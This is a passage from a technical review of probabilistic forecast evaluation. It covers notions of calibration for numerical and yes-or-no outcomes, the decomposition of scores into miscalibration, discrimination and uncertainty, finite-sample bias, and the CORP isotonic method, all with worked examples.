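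Their doubt about a separate sharpness criterion is better founded, and Tsyplakov shares it despite his proof. Perfect auto-calibration is hard or even impossible to achieve, so forecasts rarely meet the condition in "subject to calibration". He still values the principle as an insight into good forecasting, but would choose between forecasters by their mean scores.

Shortly before, Bröcker had offered a different answer to the conjecture, which he reinterpreted in his own framework. He shows that, of all the forecasts for which a given forecast is sufficient, the recalibrated version of that forecast has the best expected score. If the score is strictly proper, it is the only one that does. His result has the advantage of covering forecasters who start out miscalibrated, but it doesn't cover the concentration of forecasts and can't be used to compare two forecasters who know different things.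 *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes the principle more modestly, as a way of picking the better of two calibrated forecasts, which it attributes to Gneiting and colleagues. The equality of expected score and average entropy is enough for that purpose, provided that both forecasts are auto-calibrated.

### Calibration and resolution

Pohle proposes to replace sharpness with resolution, his name for DSC. His calibration-resolution principle is that minimizing expected loss is the same as jointly minimizing MCB and maximizing DSC. This follows from the three-term identity because the forecaster cannot change UNC. Under auto-calibration, the principle reduces to the sharpness principle. It also applies to single-number forecasts, which have no width and therefore no sharpness.

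His main reason for the change is that forecasters often have to trade one term against the other. A model with more variables may carry more information but also more estimation error. In the running example, the noisy forecaster issues N(m + e, 1), where the error e has variance v. Her expected logarithmic score is 1.419 + v/2. If she ignores what she sees and issues N(0, 2), it is 1.766. Using the noisy information therefore improves her expected score only if v is below 0.693. With v = 0.5, her DSC is 0.203 and her MCB 0.106, so she gains 0.097 over the climatological forecast. With v = 1, as before, her MCB exceeds her DSC, and she loses 0.153. Her sharpness is the same for both values of v, so it can't guide the choice, and a rule that admits only perfectly calibrated forecasts would exclude her forecast even when it is better than the climatological one.

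Pohle's version better describes what lowers the loss. It doesn't assume calibration, and it has no counterexamples because it restates an identity. But Pohle acknowledges that DSC is much harder to estimate than sharpness when forecasts are full distributions, so he expects sharpness to keep a role in evaluating them.

That role is safest for yes-or-no events, where the evaluator can check auto-calibration directly. For most other outcomes the check is difficult, and Resin and colleagues warn that forecasts can pass a weaker test while being far from auto-calibrated. If two forecasters both pass such a test, the sharper one may know more or may be overconfident in a way the test misses. Their mean scores are a better basis for choosing between them than the widths of their forecasts.

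## Degrees of calibration for numerical outcomes

Auto-calibration is hard to check for numerical outcomes, so statisticians have defined weaker notions that group cases by a single feature of the forecast, such as its median or the probability it gives to frost. Nearly all of these notions are equivalent for yes-or-no events, but they differ for numerical outcomes, where a forecast can satisfy several of them and still be visibly wrong.

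### Why one notion is enough for yes-or-no events

A forecast is threshold calibrated if

P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every t.

On days when the forecaster gave a 30% probability to temperatures of at most 10 degrees, the temperature should be at most 10 degrees 30% of the time, even if she issued many different distributions on those days. The same must hold for every other probability and threshold. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting introduced this notion in 2021.

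For a yes-or-no event coded 1 or 0, the only threshold that matters is 0, where F(0) = 1 − p. F(0) therefore determines p and the whole forecast, so threshold calibration and auto-calibration are the same condition.

Probabilistic calibration is also the same condition, by the theorem of Gneiting and Ranjan mentioned earlier. Suppose the event happens with frequency q on the days with forecast p. The evaluator draws the PIT value uniformly between 0 and 1 − p if the event doesn't happen, and between 1 − p and 1 if it does. The density of the PIT values on those days is then (1 − q)/(1 − p) to the left of 1 − p and q/p to the right. These heights are equal only if q = p. Otherwise the density jumps at 1 − p, and no other forecast produces a jump there to cancel it. So if the PIT is uniform, every stated probability must be correct.

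With three ordered outcomes, each forecast can have two jumps, and different forecasts can share them. Errors in one forecast can then hide errors in another.

### Three forecasts for two towns

Two examples from *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* show how this happens. A forecaster gives probabilities for low, middle and high rainfall, and issues each of three forecasts on a third of all days. She does this in two towns, where the actual frequencies differ:

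| Forecast (low, middle, high) | Frequencies in town A | Frequencies in town B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

She is not auto-calibrated in either town. In town A, for example, middle rainfall occurs on 10% of the days with the first forecast, which gives it a probability of 25%. But she is marginally calibrated in both towns, because each outcome occurs on a third of all days and her probabilities for it average a third.

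To check probabilistic calibration, divide the PIT values into quarters. Under the first forecast, low rainfall gives a PIT value between 0 and 0.5, middle rainfall one between 0.5 and 0.75, and high rainfall one above 0.75. In town A the four quarters therefore have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4. The other forecasts work the same way:

| Forecast | Quarters in town A | Quarters in town B |
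|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25, 0.25, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Second | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 |
| Third | 0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 |

Within each quarter the values are spread evenly, so the PIT is exactly uniform in town A but not in town B.

The forecasts in both towns pass the threshold check. The second and third forecasts each give low rainfall a probability of 0.25, and low rainfall follows them 10% and 40% of the time, which averages 25%. The first and second forecasts each give "at most middle" a probability of 0.75. The actual frequencies are 60% and 90% in town A, and 90% and 60% in town B, so the average is 75% in both. The remaining probabilities are all 0.5 and match the actual frequencies. Three outcomes are therefore enough to show that forecasts can satisfy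 the other notions without being auto-calibrated (town A), and can be threshold calibrated without being probabilistically calibrated (town B).

Now make rainfall continuous, with low meaning anything from 0 to 1, middle from 1 to 2, and high from 2 to 3, spread evenly within each range. The PIT calculation doesn't change, so the forecasts for town A are still probabilistically and marginally calibrated. But there are new thresholds to check. At 1.5, the first forecast gives a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, the second 1/2 and the third 3/8. Grouping days by F(1.5) now isolates the first forecast, and after that forecast the actual frequency is

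5/10 + ½ × 1/10 = 11/20.

The forecast probability is 62.5% but the true probability is 55%, so threshold calibration fails. This example proves Gneiting and Ranjan's conjecture that auto-calibration is stronger than probabilistic and marginal calibration together.

### Calibration of quantiles

Instead of fixing a threshold and grouping days by its probability, an evaluator can fix a probability level α and group days by the forecast quantile. A forecast is quantile calibrated if

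F⁻¹(α) = the α-quantile of Y given F⁻¹(α), for every α between 0 and 1.

On the days when the forecast 0.9 quantile of a river's level is 5 metres, the 0.9 quantile of the actual levels should also be 5 metres.

Conditional exceedance calibration uses the same groups but looks at the PIT value Z:

P(Z ≤ α | F⁻¹(α)) = α for every α between 0 and 1.

Mason and colleagues used this idea for ensemble weather forecasts in 2007. If the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing, Z is at most 0.9 exactly when the river is at most 5 metres. Both notions then require the river to be at most 5 metres on 90% of those days.

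They differ when distributions have jumps, because small changes in the probabilities then often leave the quantiles unchanged. This makes quantile calibration rather lenient, even for yes-or-no events. Suppose a forecaster says 20% or 80%, equally often, and the event happens 10% or 90% of the time, respectively. Her forecasts are too cautious, but they are quantile calibrated, since every forecast quantile is either 0 or 1 and correct for its group. The other conditional notions all coincide for yes-or-no events. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* used a stricter definition of quantile calibration, which compares the whole set of α-quantiles when there is more than one. That definition reduces to auto-calibration for yes-or-no events, but Resin and colleagues dropped it because they saw little practical use for it.

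### Isotonic calibration

Arnold and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic conditional laws*, proposed a notion of calibration that is closer to auto-calibration. It relies on an ordering of distributions, in which one distribution is lower than another if it gives at least as much probability to outcomes at or below each threshold. For example, N(18, 4) is lower than N(20, 4). Distributions whose distribution functions cross, such as N(20, 4) and N(20, 9), are not ordered.

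A forecast is isotonically calibrated if no order-preserving correction improves its expected CRPS:

E CRPS(F, Y) ≤ E CRPS(h(F), Y)

for every rule h that turns forecast distributions into other distributions and never makes a lower forecast into a higher one. Arnold and Ziegel's own definition uses a conditional distribution restricted to increasing relationships, and they prove that this distribution minimizes the expected CRPS. If the inequality held for every rule h, and not just the order-preserving ones, the forecast would be auto-calibrated.

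The two towns illustrate the difference. From lowest to highest, the three rainfall forecasts give "at most middle" probabilities of 75%, 75% and 50%. In town B the actual frequencies are 90%, 60% and 50%. These fall as the forecasts rise, as they should, so an order-preserving correction can adopt them, and the forecasts for town B are not isotonically calibrated. In town A the frequencies are 60%, 90% and 50%. An order-preserving correction cannot adopt these, because heavy rain would then be more likely after the lowest forecast than after the second. The best such correction pools the two forecasts and gives both a probability of 75%, as the forecaster already did. The same pooling happens for low rainfall, so her forecasts for town A are isotonically calibrated.

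Isotonic calibration therefore allows an error only when correcting it would reverse the order of the forecasts. This seems sensible because such reversals are often noise in real data. An evaluator can also check for isotonic calibration by using isotonic distributional regression to fit the best order-preserving correction to her record, then comparing the result with the original forecasts. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* calls this check straightforward.

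### Which notions imply which

The hierarchy below combines the results of Arnold and Ziegel with those of Resin and colleagues, who published the most recent version in June 2026. "Quantile coverage" is what they call unconditional quantile calibration. For continuous outcomes, it means that a share α of all outcomes fall at or below the forecast α-quantile.

| Notion | Implies | Does not imply |
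|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | all the others | – |
| Isotonic | threshold, quantile | auto-calibration |
| Conditional exceedance | quantile, probabilistic | auto-calibration |
| Threshold | marginal | quantile, probabilistic |
| Quantile | quantile coverage | threshold, probabilistic, marginal |
| Probabilistic | quantile coverage | marginal, threshold |
| Marginal | – | quantile coverage, probabilistic |

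Whether conditional exceedance calibration implies threshold calibration is still open. Resin and colleagues conjecture that it does.

Several of the implications come from averaging. Threshold calibration makes P(Y ≤ t) equal to F(t) within each group of days, so the two are also equal on average over all days, which is marginal calibration. Likewise, averaging the conditional exceedance condition over all days gives probabilistic calibration.

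In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecaster issues the first of the three rainfall forecasts on 60% of days and each of the other two on 20%. The outcome frequencies after each forecast are those of town B, except that after the second they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Her forecasts are threshold calibrated, but only 46% of outcomes are at or below the forecast median.

A forecast with both threshold and quantile calibration is not always probabilistically calibrated, although Arnold and Ziegel state that it is. The original forecasts for town B, which have three separate outcomes, meet both conditions, but their PIT values fall in the second quarter 20% of the time and in the third 30% of the time. For forecasts with jumps, quantile calibration guarantees only quantile coverage.

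*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* proves that quantile and conditional exceedance calibration are equivalent if all the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing on the same interval. If the forecaster also chooses from only countably many distributions, threshold calibration is equivalent to both, and all three imply probabilistic and marginal calibration. The equivalences hold because F(t) = α means the same as F⁻¹(α) = t for such distributions, so grouping by probabilities and grouping by quantiles produce the same groups. The countability condition may be unnecessary, and it is easy to meet in practice, since a forecaster can round the parameters of her distributions.

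### A forecast that passes every practical check

Even where these notions merge, they remain weaker than auto-calibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* shows this with two equally likely forecasts whose distribution functions coincide over the lower half of the range. Here is a version with round numbers, in which outcomes are spread evenly within each interval:

| Interval | Forecast 1 | Actual | Forecast 2 | Actual |
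|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At any threshold up to 2, both forecasts give the same probability, so the evaluator pools them and their errors cancel. Above 2, their probabilities differ, so the evaluator can tell them apart, but there each forecast is correct. The forecasts pass the threshold, quantile and conditional exceedance checks, as well as the PIT histogram and marginal calibration plot. They are even isotonically calibrated, because forecast 1 is the higher of the two but more often precedes very low outcomes. But someone who receives forecast 1 would put the risk of a value below 1 at 25% when it is really 45%.

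In 2021, Sahoo and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which this forecaster would fail. It requires the PIT values to be uniform within every group of cases that share the same F(t). At t = 3 the two forecasts give 0.6 and 0.9, so they fall into different groups, and the PIT values for forecast 1 are far from uniform. This test is still weaker than auto-calibration, because in a similar example with four forecasts, the forecaster passes it without being auto-calibrated.

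### Forecasts made of random draws

The earlier forecaster who issues n random draws from the overall distribution of outcomes is marginally calibrated, because her distribution function equals the true one on average. But for continuous outcomes, Resin and colleagues show that she satisfies none of the other notions in the table.

Her forecasts don't even have quantile coverage. With ten draws, her 0.9 quantile is the ninth smallest value. The outcome is equally likely to have any of the eleven possible ranks among the draws, so it falls below the ninth value with probability 9/11, or 82% instead of 90%. With 50 draws, the probability is 45/51, or 88%.

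Resin and colleagues stress the practical importance of this example because many methods produce forecasts as samples, including weather ensembles and generative neural networks, which are trained to produce random values resembling the data. Coverage falls short by the same amount whether the draws come from the overall distribution or the ideal one. In the running example, if a generative model has learned N(m, 1) perfectly and issues ten draws from it as its forecast, the expected CRPS is (1 + 1/10) × 0.564 = 0.621 instead of 0.564. With 50 draws, it is 0.575. So a forecast that fails these checks may come from a perfect model with too few draws.

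The rank histogram has the opposite weakness. It is flat for both samplers because each draws from the same distribution as the outcome. A flat rank histogram therefore doesn't show that the sample, treated as a distribution, has accurate quantiles.

### Names that mean different things

Anyone who compares results across papers has to check the definitions, because several of these names have more than one meaning:

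- In machine learning, "quantile calibration" often refers to a condition that Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon used in 2018. It requires a share p of all outcomes to fall at or below the forecast p-quantile. This is an unconditional notion, equivalent to probabilistic calibration for continuous, strictly increasing forecasts, and it is much weaker than quantile calibration as defined here. The unfocused forecaster satisfies it.
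- Conditional exceedance calibration is not a stricter form of the "exceedance calibration" of Gneiting and colleagues. The climatological forecaster has the former, like every auto-calibrated forecaster, but not the latter.
- In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), "isotonic calibration" is a method for correcting predictions with isotonic regression rather than a property that forecasts may have.
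- Sahoo and colleagues use "threshold calibration" for their stricter test.
- For class labels, some authors use "marginal calibration" for a condition on each class probability separately, which is closer to threshold calibration.

The unconditional notions of calibration remain popular partly because they are easy to test. For example, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* uses a notion in which PIT values are uniform when averaged over test points, because an evaluator can estimate this property on new data and reject a model that fails.

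### A different miscalibration term for each notion

The choice of notion also changes the decomposition. MCB is the score that recalibration would save, and each conditional notion comes with its own kind of recalibration. For auto-calibration, the recalibrated probability at a threshold z is Q(z), as before. For threshold calibration it is R(z) = P(Y ≤ z | F(z)), the average of Q(z) over all cases with the same F(z). The cross term vanishes as it did in Murphy's derivation, which leaves

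E (F(z) − Q(z))² = E (F(z) − R(z))² + E (Q(z) − R(z))².

Integrated over z, the left-hand side is the MCB of the CRPS under auto-calibration, and the first term on the right is its MCB under threshold calibration. The second term on the right is never negative, so MCB under threshold calibration, the weaker notion, is no larger than under auto-calibration. Any reduction in MCB reduces DSC by the same amount.

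For the three rainfall forecasts in town B, with the outcomes coded 1, 2 and 3, the terms are:

| Notion | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Isotonic | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.028 |
| Quantile | 0 | 0.028 |

The forecasts beat the constant forecast by 0.028 in every row. But depending on the notion of calibration, the same forecaster is either perfectly calibrated with little information or miscalibrated with twice as much.

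Arnold and colleagues prove that, for the CRPS, MCB is always largest for auto-calibration, followed by isotonic calibration and then by threshold and quantile calibration, which have no fixed order between them. They applied all four to one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of precipitation at Frankfurt Airport, which had a mean CRPS of 0.75. MCB was 0.16 for threshold calibration, 0.18 for quantile calibration and 0.34 for isotonic calibration. The estimate for auto-calibration was degenerate, equal to the entire mean CRPS. The isotonic figure is more than twice the threshold figure for the same forecasts and outcomes.

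Restricting the form of the correction has a similar effect. If an evaluator allows only linear corrections, MCB measures how much such a correction would improve the score, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* points out. Any remaining nonlinear error lowers DSC instead of raising MCB.

A weak notion of calibration can also credit an improvement to the wrong term. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) examines seven image classifiers that gave probabilities for ten classes. One recalibration method adjusted each class probability separately, without making the results add up to 1. Under a split that checks each class on its own, MCB fell from 0.063 to 0.009 (in hundredths of a Brier score unit per class). But the Brier score rose from 0.781 to 1.832, and the share of wrong classifications rose from 4.9% to 11.0%. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lowered the score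 to 1.237. The class-by-class split credits this gain entirely to better discrimination and even shows a higher MCB. A split based on auto-calibration attributes most of the gain to lower miscalibration, which makes more sense because probabilities that don't add up to 1 can't match the actual frequencies of all ten classes.

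## Estimating the three terms from a finite sample

For yes-or-no events one notion of calibration is enough, but the evaluator still has to estimate the recalibrated forecast from a limited record. Here are six days on which a forecaster never issued the same probability twice:

| Forecast chance of rain | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (1) or dry (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

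The squared errors add up to 1.07, so the mean Brier score is 0.178. Murphy's formulas group days by forecast. Here each group contains a single day, so its observed frequency is that day's outcome. MCB, the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, therefore equals the Brier score, 0.178. DSC and UNC both equal the variance of the outcomes, 0.25.

The split is 0.178 = 0.178 − 0.25 + 0.25, which gives the evaluator no information. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that this happens whenever all forecasts are distinct. It also happened with the earlier forecasts made of random draws.

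### Sorting forecasts into bins

The usual remedy is to put similar forecasts into one bin and compare their average with the observed frequency. With two bins, split at 0.5, the average forecasts are 0.267 and 0.767 and the observed frequencies are 1/3 and 2/3. MCB is then 0.007. With three bins of equal width it is 0.121:

| Grouping | MCB | DSC | UNC | MCB − DSC + UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.229 |
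| Three bins | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.204 |
| One day per bin | 0.178 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.178 |

The problem also occurs in real records much longer than six days. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins look drastically different.

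The last column of the table shows another problem. The three terms no longer add up to the score of 0.178, because they ignore differences between forecasts in the same bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive what is missing:

mean Brier score = MCB − DSC + UNC + WBV − WBC.

WBV, the within-bin variance, is the average squared difference between each forecast and its bin's average forecast. WBC, the within-bin covariance term, is twice the average product of that difference and the difference between the outcome and the bin's observed frequency. With two bins, WBV is 0.016 and WBC is 0.067, so adding WBV to 0.229 and subtracting WBC gives 0.178. The covariance is large mainly because, in the upper bin, rain followed the two higher forecasts but not the lowest.

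Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The mean score was 0.19, but with few bins the three traditional terms added up to as much as 25% more than that. The within-bin terms were substantial with five bins or fewer.

They prefer to add the two extra terms to DSC, partly because a one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove them. The resulting "generalized resolution" depends less on the bins than DSC does. The difference between the two is the loss from giving users only the bin averages. In the six-day record, replacing the forecasts with their bin averages, 0.267 and 0.767, would raise the score from 0.178 to 0.229.

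### Why a calibrated forecaster looks miscalibrated

Even if forecasts take only a few values, so that binning loses nothing, chance inflates MCB. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and says pₖ on nₖ days. The observed frequency qₖ still varies around pₖ, with variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ, and this variance is the expected value of (qₖ − pₖ)². MCB weights each group by nₖ/N, so nₖ cancels:

expected MCB = (1/N) Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

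Suppose she uses the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 equally often over 100 days. The sum is 1.675, so her expected MCB is about 0.017, a tenth of her expected score of 0.1675, although the true value is zero. With 1,000 days it would be 0.0017. With ten days, one for each value, it would be 0.1675, the entire expected score. The useless split that occurs when all forecasts are distinct is an extreme case of this same bias.

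The other terms are biased too. Her expected DSC is 0.098 instead of 0.0825, and her expected UNC is 0.248 instead of 0.25. The errors in the three terms cancel in the mean score, which is unbiased. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that in general the estimate of MCB is too high and that of UNC too low, while DSC can err either way. For example, DSC is too low for a perfect forecaster, because its estimate always equals the estimate of UNC.

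Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, describes the same problem in terms of the score after recalibration, which looks better in a finite sample than it really is. For the forecaster with ten values, the refinement averages 0.151 in samples of 100 days, but no recalibration could bring her expected score below 0.1675. An evaluator who relied on the sample would therefore overestimate how much recalibration could improve her score.

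Machine learning researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this measure is also biased, most severely for perfectly calibrated models. The bias can lead a researcher to choose the wrong recalibration method. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

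### Correcting the bias

Ferro and Fricker estimate the part of MCB that comes from chance and subtract it. Since qₖ(1 − qₖ) is on average slightly smaller than pₖ(1 − pₖ), they multiply it by nₖ/(nₖ − 1):

corrected MCB = MCB − (1/N) Σ nₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)/(nₖ − 1),

where the sum covers groups with at least two cases. They subtract the same amount from DSC, then add r(1 − r)/(N − 1) to both DSC and UNC, where r is the base rate. The total stays the same.

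In the earlier record of 100 days, with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, this correction lowers MCB from 0.010 to 0.0057, so nearly half of the apparent miscalibration may be due to chance. DSC falls from 0.040 to 0.038, and UNC rises from 0.25 to 0.2525. That UNC value is impossible for a yes-or-no event, because r(1 − r) never exceeds 0.25. The correction can also push MCB below zero, its minimum. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, suggests a modification that keeps every term within its possible range.

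Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. Groups with a single case are part of the difficulty, because variance can't be estimated from one outcome. If all forecasts are distinct, the correction to MCB is zero and the split remains useless. Bröcker also recommends better estimators for the Brier and logarithmic scores.

The correction reduces a systematic error that is often smaller than the sampling noise. Siegert simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each, with a true MCB of 0.034. The traditional estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. But individual estimates varied with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the correction reduced the mean squared error of the MCB estimate by only about 5%.

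The correction matters more when the true MCB is close to zero. Siegert also examined ten years of daily forecasts of whether Dresden's maximum temperature would be more than 5 degrees above normal. With ten bins, the correction cut the estimated MCB from 0.0009 to 0.0004, which is less than one standard deviation from zero. DSC barely changed, from 0.0542 to 0.0537.

### The CORP method

The evaluator still has to choose the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan let the data choose them, on the assumption that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. They call their method CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV). PAV computes the isotonic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, the best-fitting function that never decreases. For the six days it works like this:

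1. Sort the days by forecast and start with the outcomes: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.
2. The second value, 1, is higher than the third, 0. Replace both with their average: 0, ½, ½, 0, 1, 1.
3. The fourth value, 0, is now lower than the ½ before it. Pool it with that block: 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.
4. The values no longer decrease anywhere, so stop.

These values are the recalibrated forecasts. The middle block works as a bin, with one wet day in three, but nobody had to choose its edges. Siegert's three mean scores are 0.178 for the original forecasts, 0.111 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for the constant forecast of one half. They give MCB = 0.178 − 0.111 = 0.067, DSC = 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139 and UNC = 0.25, and MCB − DSC + UNC exactly equals the original score.

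Neither MCB nor DSC can be negative. PAV finds the lowest mean Brier score that any nondecreasing function of the forecast can achieve on the record. These functions include the one that leaves every forecast unchanged, so recalibration can't worsen the score, and MCB is at least zero. They also include the one that always returns the base rate, so DSC is at least zero too. The same PAV values are optimal under every proper score, so both results hold for all proper scores. Under the logarithmic score, the six days give an MCB of 0.193, a DSC of 0.375 and a UNC of 0.693.

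*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* notes that this argument works for any recalibration method that minimizes the score in question and can reproduce both the original forecasts and a constant. It doesn't cover logistic curves, which generally can't reproduce the original forecasts, or bins. With two bins, the bin frequencies score 0.222 on the six days, worse than the original forecasts' 0.178, so Siegert's recipe gives an MCB of −0.044.

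For the forecasts at Niamey, which cover July to September 2016, CORP gives these terms:

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Climatological reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model using past data only | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

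The ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. But its DSC was higher than that of the climatological reference, so its poor score came from miscalibration rather than a lack of information. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. With only 86 days, the smaller differences in the table may well be noise.

With more data, the CORP estimates converge to the true frequencies if those frequencies never decrease as the forecast increases. A fixed number of bins generally leaves a bias that more data can't remove. Using more bins reduces this bias but leaves fewer cases in each bin. With m bins of equal size and n cases, the variance grows like m/n and the squared bias shrinks like 1/m², so the best m grows like the cube root of n. With that many bins, binning converges as fast as CORP, but CORP had the smallest errors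 at every sample size in the simulations of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan. PAV also works for forecasts of means and quantiles.

### What the monotonicity assumption costs

If the observed frequencies rise with the forecast, as in the record of 100 days, PAV keeps Murphy's groups and gives the same terms. If they don't, PAV pools the groups that are out of order. Prati and Johari show that CORP's MCB and DSC for the Brier score are never larger than Murphy's. Miscalibration that reverses the order of the forecasts lowers DSC instead of raising MCB.

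The forecaster who always swaps rain and no rain is the extreme case. Murphy's split gives her an MCB of 1 and a DSC of 0.25. PAV pools all her days into one block at the base rate, so her MCB is 0.75 and her DSC is zero. CORP therefore can't detect information that a user could recover by reversing the forecasts. This limitation seems minor in practice, because few forecasters consistently get the direction wrong.

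### Consistency bands

A CORP reliability diagram plots the PAV values against the original forecasts. Even for a calibrated forecaster, the curve strays from the diagonal by chance. To show how far, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan add a consistency band around the diagonal. They simulate new outcomes assuming every stated probability is correct, run PAV on them, and repeat this many times. The 90% band contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each forecast value. For large samples, they replace the simulation with a formula. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration if the cases are independent, which consecutive days of weather may not be.

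Locating the true curve requires a confidence band, which surrounds the estimate, whereas a consistency band surrounds the diagonal. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, warn that resampling methods can fail for isotonic regression even in large samples. They construct a band that is valid for any sample size if the true frequencies never decrease with the forecast. For example, among forecasts between 0.3 and 0.4, the event's average frequency is at least its true probability at 0.3 and at most its true probability at 0.4. An upper limit on the group's frequency is therefore also an upper limit on the true probability for every forecast up to 0.3, and a lower limit applies in the same way to every forecast from 0.4 upwards. The band combines these limits over all possible groups, with an allowance for the number of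 groups.

The confidence band needs at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow, but it can support the conclusion that a model is well calibrated, whereas a significance test can only reject calibration. In a large dataset on low birth weight, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard test based on bins, clearly rejected a model's calibration. But the confidence band contained the whole diagonal and showed that any miscalibration was small for the low probabilities that mattered most.

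### Fitting and scoring on the same outcomes

CORP removes the need to choose bins, but MCB is still biased upward because the evaluator fits PAV and scores it on the same outcomes. If the forecasts for the six days were perfectly calibrated, MCB would average 0.110 over the 64 possible sequences of wet and dry days, weighted by their probabilities. The actual MCB of 0.067 is lower, so it is no evidence of miscalibration.

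Measuring MCB as a distance doesn't solve the problem. The average squared distance between the six forecasts and their PAV values is 0.023, about a third of the MCB. The two numbers are equal in Murphy's split, but pooling makes them differ. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) finds a similar gap for forecasts of a mean. In its example, where the true MCB is 1.227, the distance version gave 0.993 and the difference between mean scores gave 1.259.

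Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, use CORP with this caveat in mind. They trained classifiers to predict, from the internal state of a language model, whether a passage answers a question. One classifier learned from unanswerable questions with their original passages, and the other from the same questions with the passages deleted. On 1,312 new questions, the results for the model Qwen2.5-7B were:

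| Training passages | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Deleted | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.152 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the difference in score comes from discrimination (DSC). Zhang and colleagues warn that fitting PAV to the evaluation data can give optimistic results, so they use the decomposition descriptively and base their main comparison on the Brier score. The difference in DSC is probably more reliable than either classifier's DSC alone, because PAV uses the same outcomes for both and the optimism should partly cancel.

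An evaluator can avoid the optimism by fitting the recalibration on separate data, but this leaves less data for the evaluation, and the estimated terms are no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* instead recommends a straight-line recalibration, which overfits less and allows tests of whether two forecasters differ in MCB or DSC. In November 2026, Resin listed the possible biases of isotonic estimates for class probabilities as a question for future research.

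## Splitting the loss of mean, quantile and interval forecasts

A forecast for a yes-or-no event is a single number, so an evaluator can sort the cases by forecast and recalibrate the forecasts. She can do nearly the same for a numerical outcome by reducing each forecast distribution to one number, such as its mean or its 0.9 quantile. Many regression models already produce only one number, but each such number describes only one aspect of the distribution.

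### Calibration for a mean or a quantile

Statisticians call a rule that turns a distribution into a number a functional. Write T for the functional and x for the forecast of it. The forecast is calibrated for T if

T(Y | x) = x,

where T(Y | x) is the value of T for the outcomes that follow the forecast x. If T is the mean, temperatures on the days with a forecast of 20 degrees must average 20 degrees. If T is a quantile, this is quantile calibration, as defined earlier, but at one level only.

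Mean calibration matters to insurers because it means that each group of customers who pay the same price covers its own claims on average. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) gives an example in which half of the cases have a true mean of 2, a quarter have 6 and a quarter have 10. A model that forecasts 2 for the first group and 8 for the other two is calibrated, and so is a model that forecasts 5 for everyone. If the forecasts are used as insurance prices, customers with a true mean of 6 subsidise those with 10 under the first model, even though the customers who pay 8 cover their claims on average.

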